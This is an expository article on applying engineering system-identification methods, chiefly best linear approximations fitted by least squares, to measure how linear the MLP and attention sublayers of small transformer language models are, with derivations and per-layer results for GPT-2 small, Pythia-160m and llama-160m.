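# System identification methods for characterizing what transformer sublayers compute

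## Treating a sublayer as a system to be identified

System identification is the engineering practice of building a mathematical model of a system from records of its inputs and outputs. An engineer studying an amplifier or an aircraft wing applies a test signal, measures the response, and looks for a simple model that reproduces the response well enough. The discipline began with linear systems in the late 1950s and now has many methods for nonlinear ones.

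The same tools apply to the parts of a trained transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Each layer of a transformer has two sublayers: an attention module, which moves information between positions in a text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. Both map input vectors to output vectors, so a researcher can record the input-output pairs and test how simple a model can reproduce them. Direct attempts are few and recent. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) and *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) fitted linear models to the MLPs of networks with between 124 million and 2.8 billion parameters (learned numbers), which is small by current standards.

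### What the sublayers compute

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. GPT-2, a family of models OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and reads up to 1,024 at a time (Radford, Wu and colleagues, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). The smallest model, GPT-2 small, has 12 layers and holds a vector of 768 numbers at each token position.

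That vector starts as an embedding, a learned list of numbers for the token. Every sublayer reads the vector and adds its output to it, so at any depth the vector equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier sublayers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. "Sublayer" here means the module alone, without the skip connection that carries the stream around it. The distinction affects any measurement of linearity. Balogh points out that if an MLP's output is small relative to the stream, their sum is nearly linear in the input even if the MLP itself is highly nonlinear.

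In GPT-2, layer normalization rescales the stream before a sublayer reads it. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ to each coordinate:

$$\mathrm{LN}(z)=\gamma\odot\frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}+\beta .$$

Some newer models, such as Llama 2, use RMSNorm, which skips the centering and divides by the root mean square. Both normalizations are nonlinear because the divisor depends on the vector. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, note that layer normalization becomes affine (a linear map plus a constant) if $\sigma$ is treated as fixed. An investigator therefore has to say whether the inputs were recorded before or after normalization. Balogh records them after it, so the fitted system excludes the division.

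The MLP, which many papers call the feed-forward network, is a linear map, a one-variable function applied to each coordinate, and another linear map:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}}x+b_{\text{in}})+b_{\text{out}} .$$

In GPT-2 small, $W_{\text{in}}$ maps 768 inputs to 3,072 hidden values, called neurons, and $W_{\text{out}}$ maps these back to 768 outputs. Including the biases, the MLP has 4,722,432 parameters. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, for $\phi$. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoothed ReLU defined as $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The function $\phi$ is the only nonlinear part of the MLP. Without it, the two matrices and their biases would combine into one affine map with 590,592 parameters, about an eighth of the original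 number.

Many later models use a gated version, SwiGLU, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, introduced:

$$\mathrm{SwiGLU}(x)=W_2\big(\mathrm{Swish}(Wx)\odot Vx\big),\qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

A gated layer applies two linear maps to the same input, passes one result through a smooth ReLU-like function, and multiplies the two coordinate by coordinate. This takes three matrices where the older MLP has two, so Shazeer cut the hidden width from 3,072 to 2,048 in a 768-wide model to keep the parameter count equal. The gated layers predicted held-out text better, and Shazeer offered no explanation. PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen use the design, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

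An attention sublayer consists of several heads that work in parallel and add their outputs; GPT-2 small has 12 per layer. Leaving out constants, a head at position $i$ computes

$$h_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h})} .$$

The query $q_i=W_Qx_i$ and the key $k_j=W_Kx_j$ are linear functions of the vectors at positions $i$ and $j$. They each have $d_h$ entries, which is 64 in GPT-2 small. The dot product of the query with each key gives one score per position, and the softmax on the right turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The head then averages the vectors with these weights and multiplies the average by the matrix $W_{OV}$. The sum stops at $j=i$ because the model must predict each token without using the ones that follow.

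### The identification workflow

*Nonlinear System Identification* (Schoukens and Ljung, 2019), a guide for practicing engineers, lists the main components of the procedure as the data, the set of candidate models and the estimation method, followed by validation. The investigator chooses inputs that cover the intended use, picks a family of models, and estimates the parameters, usually by minimizing the summed squared difference between recorded and modeled outputs. Most families also require choosing a model order, such as the degree of a polynomial or the length of memory. If the optimizer finds the best fit, a larger model from the same family fits the estimation data at least as well as a smaller one, so the investigator has to choose the order using data that was not used for estimation. If the model fails validation, the investigator goes back and changes the family or the experiment.

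The Wiener-Hammerstein benchmark, a standard test case in system identification, is an electronic circuit with a saturating element between two linear filters, driven by filtered Gaussian noise. *Generalized Gated Recurrent Neural Networks for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026) uses 80,000 samples from this benchmark for training and 20,000 for validation, and takes its final score from a separate test record. Balogh's work on transformers divides its data in much the same way. It fits an affine surrogate for each MLP on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, uses the next 20,000 to train a small classifier that chooses between the surrogate and the MLP, and evaluates on later text.

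Model families differ in how much they assume about a system's internals. A white-box model is derived from first principles, with every constant known. A grey-box model takes its structure from knowledge of the system and estimates some constants from data. A black-box model is a flexible family chosen without assumptions about the internals, such as a Volterra series, which extends the polynomial to systems with memory. Schoukens and Ljung classify Wiener and Hammerstein models, which are chains of linear filters and one-variable nonlinearities, as grey-box models because simple qualitative reasoning about a device often suggests the chain.

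### Why fit a system whose formula is known

On this scale, a transformer sublayer is already fully white-box, because anyone who has its weights can compute its exact output for any input. But inspecting the weights does not show which part of the formula the model's actual inputs use.

A single ReLU neuron illustrates the difference. Suppose its pre-activation $z$, the input to the ReLU, is normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance 1. The best straight-line approximation to the neuron has slope $\Phi(m)$ and explains a fraction $\Phi(m)^2/\mathrm{Var}[\max(0,z)]$ of the output's variance. The values below come from Gaussian integrals, not from measurements on any model.

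| Mean of the pre-activation | Variance of the neuron's output | Share explained by a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| −2 | 0.006 | 0.09 |

Every row uses the same formula. When the inputs lie mostly above zero, the neuron passes them through and is almost exactly linear. When they fall on both sides of the bend, a linear fit misses a quarter of the variance. In the last row the neuron is strongly nonlinear by this measure, but its output is also close to zero, so its nonlinearity may matter very little to the sublayer's output. A real MLP adds up 3,072 such neurons with correlated inputs, and although nobody can read the combined result off the matrices, a fit measures it directly.

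Fitting has a more modest aim than mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal mechanisms of neural networks (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, surveys the field). A fitted surrogate can match a sublayer's outputs while working quite differently inside. But MLPs have been hard to understand mechanistically. Elhage and colleagues built their framework on attention-only models, partly because they had "much less success in understanding MLP layers so far."

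### Memoryless and dynamic sublayers

Engineers distinguish static systems, whose output depends only on the present input, from dynamic systems, whose output also depends on past inputs. In a transformer, token position takes the place of time, so the feedforward sublayer is static and the attention sublayer is dynamic.

An MLP is a static system. "Attention Is All You Need" describes it as applied to each position "separately and identically", so every token in a corpus supplies one complete input-output pair, and the order of the pairs doesn't matter. The difficulty is the number of channels. The MLP in GPT-2 small has 768 inputs and 768 outputs, while the benchmark circuit has one of each. A model of this MLP that included every product of two inputs would need 295,296 such terms for each output.

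Attention is dynamic, meaning that its output at a position depends on the vectors at all earlier positions in the window, so the order of the data now matters. At the last position of GPT-2's window, the input is 1,024 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 786,432 numbers. An unrestricted linear map from those to 768 outputs would have about 604 million coefficients, several times the size of the whole network. Any usable model of attention must therefore take some of its structure from the attention formula, which makes it grey-box almost by necessity. The sublayer does avoid one complication of dynamic systems, since it does not feed its past outputs back into itself during a pass through the text. In engineering terms, it resembles a nonlinear finite impulse response model, which is a nonlinear function of a finite stretch of past inputs, although here the stretch lengthens as the text goes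 on.

Both kinds of sublayer also lack the measurement noise that shapes most engineering work. The same input gives the same output every time, up to rounding. A surrogate's errors on fresh tokens therefore come from the limits of its family or from imperfect estimation from finite data. Schoukens and Ljung warn that when the limits of the family dominate, the usual formulas for statistical uncertainty no longer hold, and they advise repeating the experiment with new inputs of the same class.

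### Two yardsticks

The more direct way to score a surrogate is the share of the sublayer's output variance that it explains on held-out tokens. With $y_n$ for the recorded output at token $n$, $\hat y_n$ for the surrogate's and $\bar y$ for the mean output,

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_n\lVert y_n-\hat y_n\rVert^2}{\sum_n\lVert y_n-\bar y\rVert^2} .$$

A score of 1 means perfect reproduction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the mean. Scores on held-out data can be negative. When the surrogate is the best affine map, Whipp calls this quantity linear recoverability. Because the sums run over all 768 output coordinates together, the few coordinates that vary most affect the score most. Engineers often report a percentage called the "fit" instead, equal to $100(1-\sqrt{1-R^2})$. An $R^2$ of 0.95 is a fit of only 78 percent, so figures from the two literatures are not directly comparable without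 conversion.

The other measure is how much the live model's perplexity rises when the researcher replaces the sublayer with the surrogate. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gives to each actual next token. A model with perplexity 20 is as uncertain, on average, as one choosing evenly among 20 tokens. Whipp reports the rise in points and Balogh in percent; a rise of 0.77 points from Whipp's baseline of 64.25 is 1.2 percent. Rises from different set-ups are not directly comparable, because the baseline also varies. Whipp's baseline is for GPT-2 small on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, read in stretches of 128 tokens. Radford and colleagues reported 29.41 for the smallest GPT-2 on the same collection, with different text preparation and a longer window.

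Variance explained can be a poor guide to how much a surrogate harms the model when it replaces a sublayer. In llama-160m, a small model with SwiGLU MLPs, the best affine map explains 96 percent of the variance of the first layer's MLP, yet Whipp found that replacing the MLP with this map raised perplexity by 76 points. In GPT-2 small, the same replacement at the first layer raised perplexity by only 2.6 points, although the map explained just 79 percent of the variance. Let $e$ be the surrogate's error at one position and $g$ the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the sublayer's output there. For small errors, the loss changes by about $g\cdot e$. The variance score depends on the length of $e$ and ignores $g$, so a tiny error in a direction to which later layers respond strongly can raise the loss more than a large error elsewhere.

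### Dependence on the input distribution

The ReLU example implies that a sublayer's degree of linearity depends on where its inputs fall. The same is true of nonlinear systems in general. Schoukens and Ljung illustrate this with an oscillator that has a nonlinear spring. A model fitted on one kind of input signal gave much larger errors on another, even though the two signals had almost the same maximum amplitude and power spectrum, because the second signal drove the oscillator into states that were absent from the estimation data.

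Engineers manage this by designing the test signal. They can drive a device only at chosen odd multiples of a base frequency, so that any response at the even multiples comes from even nonlinearities such as squaring. Before anyone fits a nonlinear model, the size of that response shows how much such a model could gain. Researchers who study transformers usually run ordinary text through the model instead and use whatever vectors reach the sublayer. In Whipp's recordings from an early GPT-2 layer, the input's variance is about 30 million times larger in the most varied direction than in the least varied, so text barely tests some directions. Researchers could feed designed vectors into the sublayer, but the results would then describe inputs that the model may never produce, and the reason for fitting a known formula was to learn what the formula does with the inputs the model does produce.

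Results from text could still depend on the choice of text. Whipp repeated the linear fits on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles. Across the 12 layers of each of three models, the scores correlated with those from Wikipedia at 0.95 or higher, with an average shift of 0.03 to 0.07 and a largest shift of about 0.20. The pattern across layers seems fairly robust within English prose, but Whipp did not test source code or other languages. Individual scores are less reliable. For the MLP in the eleventh layer of GPT-2 small, Whipp reports 0.67 from 15,000 tokens, 0.74 from 30,000, and an average of 0.43 when each of five consecutive blocks of the text is held out in turn. Any report of a single sublayer's score should therefore state the corpus, the sample size and how the data were split.

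## The best linear approximation of a sublayer

The best linear approximation of a sublayer is the affine map $Wx+b$ with the smallest mean squared error over a stated distribution of inputs. Schoukens and Tiels (2016), in *Identification of Block-Oriented Nonlinear Systems starting from Linear Approximations*, define it the same way for engineering systems and add that the map is best only for the chosen class of inputs.

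### The least-squares solution

Let $C_{xx}$ be the covariance matrix of the input $x$, and $C_{yx}$ the matrix of covariances between the output $y$ and the input. For any $W$, the best constant is the one that makes the average error zero, $b=\mathbb{E}[y]-W\,\mathbb{E}[x]$. The mean squared error is then

$$\operatorname{tr}(C_{yy})-2\operatorname{tr}(W C_{yx}^{\top})+\operatorname{tr}(W C_{xx}W^{\top}).$$

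Setting its derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives $WC_{xx}=C_{yx}$, so

$$W=C_{yx}C_{xx}^{-1}.$$

With one input and one output, the formula reduces to the regression slope, covariance divided by variance. For an MLP in GPT-2 small, each covariance matrix has 768 rows and columns, and one pass over the corpus is enough to compute both. *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher, 2025) applied the formula to attention sublayers in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using only the vector at the current position as input. The calculation took about 26 seconds per layer for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

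The condition $WC_{xx}=C_{yx}$ also means that the nonlinear remainder, the output minus the affine map's prediction, is uncorrelated with every input coordinate. The output variance is therefore the sum of the variances of the prediction and the remainder, and linear recoverability is the prediction's share of that sum.

Being uncorrelated with the input is a much weaker condition than being independent of it. Schoukens and Ljung give the example $y=u^3$, where $u$ is normal with mean zero and variance $v$. The best slope is $3v$, and the remainder $u^3-3vu$ is uncorrelated with $u$ even though $u$ determines it completely. For an even function such as $u^2$, the best slope is zero. A sublayer with a linear recoverability of zero can therefore still be a simple function of its input.

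Because of this hidden dependence, the usual uncertainty formulas, which assume errors independent of the input, fail for such fits. For the cubic example, Schoukens and Ljung report that the sampling variance of the fitted slope is seven times what the standard formula gives.

### Ridge regularization

The inverse of $C_{xx}$ causes trouble when the inputs hardly vary in some directions, because small accidents of the sample then produce large coefficients. Ridge regression, also known as Tikhonov regularization, adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$ to the summed squared error. Balogh computes the solution from the singular value decomposition of the centered inputs, $X_c=USV^{\top}$, with one row per token:

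$$W^{\top}=V\,\operatorname{diag}\!\left(\frac{s_j}{s_j^2+\lambda}\right)U^{\top}Y_c .$$

Here $Y_c$ holds the centered outputs, and $s_j^2$ is the number of tokens times the input variance along direction $j$. The ridge penalty multiplies the ordinary least squares coefficients for direction $j$ by $s_j^2/(s_j^2+\lambda)$. With Balogh's $\lambda$ of 0.01 and 10,000 tokens, ridge is mostly a numerical safeguard, since it halves the coefficients where the input variance is $10^{-6}$ but shrinks them by only 1 percent where it is $10^{-4}$.

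A larger penalty increases bias but reduces variance. Schoukens and Ljung give the example of an unbiased estimate, with variance 1, of a quantity whose true value is 1. Halving the estimate introduces a squared bias of 0.25 but cuts the variance to 0.25, so the expected squared error falls from 1 to 0.5. A sublayer has no measurement noise, but its nonlinear remainder varies between token samples and affects the fit similarly. If the penalty is too large, the surrogate fits worse than the best affine map, and the sublayer looks less linear than it is.

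### Gaussian inputs and average slopes

The least-squares formula needs only recorded data, so it does not show how $W$ relates to the sublayer's own weights. For an MLP with Gaussian inputs, the relation is simple. Take one neuron whose pre-activation $z$ is normal with mean $m$, variance $s^2$ and density $p$. The density satisfies $p'(z)=-\frac{z-m}{s^2}\,p(z)$, and integration by parts gives

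$$\operatorname{Cov}(\phi(z),z)=\int\phi(z)(z-m)p(z)\,dz=-s^2\!\int\phi(z)p'(z)\,dz=s^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi'(z)] .$$

Dividing by the variance $s^2$ shows that the best slope for the neuron is the average of its derivative. Statisticians call this result Stein's lemma, and engineers call it Bussgang's theorem, after Julian Bussgang's 1952 technical report. *The Bussgang Decomposition of Non-Linear Systems* (Demir and Björnson, 2020) gives the same proof.

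The step from one neuron to a whole MLP uses a special property of Gaussian variables. Any input coordinate $x_j$ splits into a part proportional to $z$ and a part independent of $z$, and the independent part contributes nothing to the covariance with $\phi(z)$. Hence, for neuron $i$,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\phi(z_i),x_j)=\mathbb{E}[\phi'(z_i)]\operatorname{Cov}(z_i,x_j).$$

Since $z=W_{\text{in}}x+b_{\text{in}}$, the covariances between pre-activations and inputs form the matrix $W_{\text{in}}C_{xx}$. Collecting the average slopes in a diagonal matrix $D$ gives $C_{yx}=W_{\text{out}}DW_{\text{in}}C_{xx}$. The input covariance then cancels from the least-squares formula:

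$$W=W_{\text{out}}\,D\,W_{\text{in}},\qquad D=\operatorname{diag}\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi'(z_i)]\big).$$

The best linear approximation replaces each neuron with its average slope. A ReLU has derivative 1 when it is active and 0 otherwise, so its average slope is the fraction of inputs that activate it.

*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) uses Stein's lemma to compute the best linear approximation from the weights and the mean and covariance of the inputs, without recorded outputs. It also covers gated layers. In a SwiGLU layer, each hidden unit multiplies $\mathrm{Swish}(u)$ by $v$, where $u$ and $v$ are linear in the input. The product rule therefore gives two average slopes per unit, $\mathbb{E}[v\,\mathrm{Swish}'(u)]$ for $u$ and $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Swish}(u)]$ for $v$.

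Belrose and Rigg tested the approach on a small ReLU network that classifies handwritten digits, modeling the images as a mixture of Gaussians. When they removed the four leading directions of the linear approximation from every image, the network's accuracy fell below 50 percent. Removing all ten reduced accuracy to near chance, although people could still read the digits. The nonlinear network therefore depended on directions taken from its linear approximation.

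The vectors inside a transformer are not Gaussian. Layer normalization, for example, fixes their length before it applies the learned scale and shift. Demir and Björnson point out that the least-squares formula still holds for other distributions, but that a separate slope for each coordinate is generally no longer enough. The derivation above holds in a weaker form for elliptically symmetric distributions, whose density is constant on ellipsoids. The matrix $D$ then contains each neuron's regression slope, $\operatorname{Cov}(\phi(z),z)/\operatorname{Var}(z)$, which can differ from its average derivative. For real text, the average-slope formula helps explain where the linear part comes from, but measuring that part requires covariances computed from recorded activations.

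### One ReLU neuron

The one-neuron figures given earlier, 73 percent and 9 percent of the variance, follow from this result. Write the ReLU as

$$\max(0,z)=\tfrac12 z+\tfrac12|z| .$$

A ReLU outputs $(z+|z|)/2$. If $z$ is standard normal, $z$ and $|z|$ are uncorrelated, so the best line has slope 0.5 and the remainder is an even function of $z$. The linear part has variance $1/4$ and the remainder has variance $(1-2/\pi)/4\approx0.091$, so the line explains $0.25/0.341$, or about 73 percent, of the output variance. Adding a squared term would raise this to about 97 percent.

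If the mean of $z$ is instead −2, the neuron is active on about 2.3 percent of inputs. The average slope drops to 0.023, and the best line is $0.023z+0.054$. The line's variance is about 0.0005 and the neuron's output has variance 0.0057, so the line explains 9 percent of the output's variance. At $z=1$, three standard deviations above the mean, the neuron's output is 1 and the line's value is 0.08. Nearly all of the output's variance comes from these rare activations, which the line cannot fit because it has to stay close to zero on the other 98 percent of inputs.

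How close a neuron is to linear depends on the full distribution of its inputs, not only on their mean and variance. If $z$ takes only the values 1 and −1, with equal probability, it has the same mean and variance as a standard normal variable, but a straight line passes through both points and explains all of the variance in the output. Schoukens and Ljung show a similar effect by fitting a line to the arctangent function with Gaussian, uniform and sinusoidal inputs of equal peak size. The slopes differ clearly, because Gaussian inputs cluster near zero, where the curve is steep, while a sine wave spends most of its time near its extremes.

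### Other ways to make an MLP linear

Several other methods replace an MLP with a matrix of the same form, $W_{\text{out}}DW_{\text{in}}$, and differ only in the slopes on the diagonal. One is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives at a particular input. It uses each neuron's slope at that input, so it is accurate nearby but can be badly wrong elsewhere. In the cubic example, the derivative at zero is 0, while the best slope is $3v$. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a network's Jacobian usually has to be recomputed for each input of interest.

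Another method freezes part of the activation function. Swish, also called SiLU, multiplies $z$ by a gate, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) holds the gate at its value for one input, which makes the function linear in $z$, with the slope of the line from the origin to the neuron's current point on the curve. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* does the same for normalization and attention. The resulting matrix reproduces the whole model's output almost exactly at the chosen input, but not at nearby inputs.

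The simplest option is to delete the activation function, which sets every slope to 1. The table compares the four choices for a single Swish neuron, using values calculated from the formulas.

| Linear replacement | Slope of the neuron | Value for a Swish neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear approximation, Gaussian inputs | $\mathbb{E}[\phi'(z)]$ | 0.50 for a standard normal $z$ |
| Jacobian at one input | $\phi'(z_0)$ | 0.93 at $z_0=1$ |
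| Frozen gate at one input | $\phi(z_0)/z_0$ | 0.73 at $z_0=1$ |
| Deleted activation function | 1 | 1.00 everywhere |

Deleting the activation function gives a much worse approximation than fitting the best line. For a ReLU neuron with a standard normal pre-activation $z$, deletion leaves an error of magnitude $\max(0,-z)$, which has the same variance as the neuron's output. Even with a refitted constant, the replacement is therefore no better than always guessing the mean. If the pre-activation's mean is −2 instead, the error variance is about 170 times the output variance, because the neuron's output was almost always zero and now always varies with its input. High linear recoverability therefore doesn't imply that an MLP would work without its activation function. Balogh's surrogates, for instance, are new matrices fitted to the outputs, not the original weights with the activation function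 removed.

The average of the Jacobians over many inputs approaches the best linear approximation if the inputs are Gaussian. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) averaged Jacobians over eight examples of a relation, such as the one between a musician and an instrument. Their map spanned many layers, from the model's internal vector for the musician to the final vector that determines the next word. It underestimated how much the output changed, so they multiplied it by a factor greater than 1. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) still fits such a factor for each relation, choosing among six values from 0.5 to 5. With Gaussian inputs and enough examples, a least-squares fit would need no such factor, so an averaged Jacobian needs checking before it is used in place of a least-squares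 fit.

The average Jacobian has an advantage over linear regression when data are scarce. In experiments by Hernandez and colleagues, it matched the model's predictions more often when both methods used eight examples. Eight input-output pairs leave a matrix with thousands of columns almost entirely undetermined, while each Jacobian contains information about every input direction.

### Under-trained linear baselines

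Many researchers fit surrogates by gradient descent, which can badly underestimate how linear a sublayer is. Whipp trained a linear layer to imitate the MLP in the second layer of GPT-2 small. After 3,000 steps, the linear layer explained about 25 percent of the MLP's output variance, while the exact least-squares solution explained 95 percent. The linear layer needed about 50,000 steps to converge.

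The cause is the uneven input variance noted earlier, which gives the input covariance matrix a condition number (the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue) of about $3\times10^7$. In plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, each step multiplies the coefficient error along a direction of variance $v_j$ by $1-\eta v_j$. The step size must stay below $2/v_{\max}$, or the error along the direction of largest variance grows. With $\eta=1/v_{\max}$, the share of the error left along direction $j$ after $k$ steps is roughly $\exp(-k\,v_j/v_{\max})$. After 3,000 steps, a direction with one hundred-thousandth of the largest variance still has 97 percent of its original error.

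An under-trained baseline can also make a nonlinear surrogate look much better than it is. Whipp's surrogate with added products of inputs came close to its final score within about 3,000 steps, because its factorized form is easier to optimize. Comparing the models at that point would have suggested that the products explained about 70 percent of the variance. Once both models had converged, the scores were 0.956 with the products and 0.954 without them.

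The exact solution can also be inaccurate because of rounding error. Single-precision (32-bit) arithmetic carries about seven significant digits, and inverting a covariance matrix with a condition number of $3\times10^7$ can lose all of them in the directions where the data vary least. Double precision avoids the problem. Decomposing the data matrix directly, as Balogh does, also avoids it, because that matrix's condition number is only the square root of the covariance matrix's, or about 5,500 here.

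Sample size also affects the measured error. Each output coordinate has 769 coefficients, including the constant. If the nonlinear remainder behaved like independent noise, a fit on 12,000 tokens would have about 7 percent more squared error on new tokens than the true best affine map, and about 6 percent less on the tokens used for the fit. The remainder depends on the input, so the real gap may be larger.

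### Which outputs dominate the score

Even an exact fit on plenty of data can give a misleading score, because of the weight that $R^2$ gives to the most variable output coordinates. Written out, the score is a weighted average:

$$R^2=\sum_k w_k R_k^2,\qquad w_k=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y_k)}{\sum_l\operatorname{Var}(y_l)} ,$$

where $R_k^2$ is the score for coordinate $k$ alone. A few high-variance coordinates can push the total close to 1 while the affine map predicts most of the others poorly.

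The GPT-2 MLP that was so slow to train has an overall score of 0.95, but Whipp found a median score of only 0.26 across its 768 output coordinates. By contrast, the first-layer MLP in Pythia-160m, a model of similar size, has an overall score of 0.92 and a median of 0.89, so the affine map predicts most of its coordinates well. Whipp reports that one output coordinate in GPT-2 has about 100 times the median variance. If the other 767 coordinates had equal variance, that one would hold only about 12 percent of the total, so the high-variance part of the output probably extends over several coordinates.

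Whipp also measures the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's output and the true one, and the results show how much the weighting can matter. The cosine averages 0.65 across tokens for GPT-2's second-layer MLP and 0.85 for the eleventh-layer MLP, although the eleventh has the lower $R^2$, at 0.74. The second-layer MLP is more linear by variance explained, but the surrogate predicts the direction of its output less accurately on a typical token.

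The weighting affects the score but not the fit. Least squares solves for each row of $W$ separately, so a high-variance output does not distort the coefficients of the others. Per-feature scores can be computed from the same fit with almost no extra computation, but they depend on the choice of coordinates, and rotating the output space would change them without changing the overall $R^2$.

Canonical correlations avoid that dependence. They are the correlations between matched pairs of input and output directions, calculated after rescaling both spaces so that every direction has equal variance. Erdogan and colleagues rank attention sublayers by the sum of $1-\rho_i^2$ over these correlations $\rho_i$. This sum is an upper bound on the share of variance that the best linear approximation leaves unexplained. The bound can be very loose, because an output direction with almost no variance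 counts as much as the one with the most variance.

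## How linear trained MLP sublayers are

Trained MLPs range from almost perfectly linear to mostly nonlinear, often within the same model. Whipp fitted the best linear approximation to each of the 36 MLPs in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160m and llama-160m, which all have 12 layers and a width of 768. The first two models use GELU, and llama-160m uses the gated SwiGLU design. For each MLP, Whipp recorded about 15,000 input-output pairs from WikiText-2, solved for the affine map exactly on 80 percent of them and scored it on the rest. The table gives the resulting linear recoverability. Whipp and Balogh both number layers from zero.

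| Layer | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Of the 36 MLPs, the most linear and the least linear are both in GPT-2, at layers 2 and 8 respectively. The three models share no trend with depth. GPT-2 is least linear from layer 5 to layer 9, while Pythia's scores rise steadily from layer 6 onward. Neighboring layers can also differ sharply. In llama-160m, the score drops from 0.98 at layer 3 to 0.39 at layer 4.

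These differences are much larger than the usual sampling error. When Whipp refitted the maps with each fifth of the text held out in turn, the scores had an average standard deviation of 0.024. The profiles were also similar on a novel and a puzzle book. However, a few scores, such as GPT-2's layer 10 score, depend heavily on the sample.

### One output direction or hundreds

A score near 1 can come from a single output direction. To count the directions, Whipp used reduced-rank regression, which finds the best affine map whose matrix has rank at most $k$. The solution follows from the ordinary fit. The predictions have covariance $WC_{xx}W^{\top}$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$, and the best rank-$k$ map keeps only the predictions along the first $k$ eigenvectors. It explains

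$$R^2_k=\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_k}{\operatorname{tr}(C_{yy})}$$

of the output variance. Whipp defines the effective rank as the smallest $k$ at which this reaches 90 percent of the full map's score.

| MLP | Linear recoverability | Median score of single output coordinates | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 2 | 0.996 | 0.16 | 1 |
| GPT-2, layer 0 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 202 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 3 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 1 |
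| Pythia-160m, layer 11 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 4 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 376 |
| llama-160m, layer 0 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 193 |

The highest score in the survey therefore reflects little more than one direction. If the affine map for GPT-2's layer 2 predicts the dominant direction perfectly and explains 16 percent of the remaining variance, that direction must hold about 99.5 percent of the output variance for the total to reach 0.996. This figure is derived from Whipp's scores, not measured, but it fits with *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026), which found that two of 768 principal directions hold 90 percent of the variance of the residual stream after block 3 of GPT-2. The affine map for Pythia's layer 0, by contrast, needs hundreds of directions.

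Whipp suggests that something close to a rank-1 map could replace the rank-1 MLPs. A rank-1 map has 2,304 parameters, including the constant, compared with 590,592 for the full affine map. However, Whipp does not report the perplexity of a model with a rank-1 surrogate, and the small part of the variance that the surrogate would drop may matter to later layers.

### Is linearity learned?

Whipp argues that training, rather than architecture, determines how linear an MLP is. The main evidence is the contrast between GPT-2 and Pythia-160m, which have the same depth, width and activation function. GPT-2 scores 0.95 at layer 1 and 0.22 at layer 8, while Pythia scores 0.45 and 0.82 at the same layers. Almost all of the gated model's scores also fall within the range of the two GELU models. The activation function is therefore of little use for predicting how linear a particular MLP will be.

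But GPT-2 and Pythia differ in other parts of their architecture. In a GPT-2 layer, the attention sublayer adds its output to the residual stream, and the MLP then reads the updated stream. In a Pythia layer, attention and MLP read the same stream in parallel. Pythia also encodes token positions differently. Balogh considers these two features the likely reason Pythia's MLPs are harder to replace with linear maps. The models were also trained on different data, and neither Whipp nor Balogh isolates the effect of any of these factors.

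The differences within a single model are better evidence for Whipp's claim, because all 12 MLPs in GPT-2 have the same formula and size. We can roughly estimate their linear share before training by assuming that the entries of $W_{\text{in}}$ are independent normal draws with standard deviation 0.02, the usual choice for GPT-2, and that the normalized inputs are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in each coordinate. Each pre-activation then has a variance of $768\times0.02^2\approx0.31$, and the Gaussian integrals give a GELU neuron a linear share of 0.81. With random output weights, the expected share for the whole MLP is also about 0.81 in every layer. If this calculated value is roughly right, training raised the linear share of some of GPT-2's MLPs, to as high as 0.996, and lowered that of others, to as low as 0.22. A direct test would be to train one architecture several times from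 different random weights and compare the profiles.

### Replacing one MLP at a time
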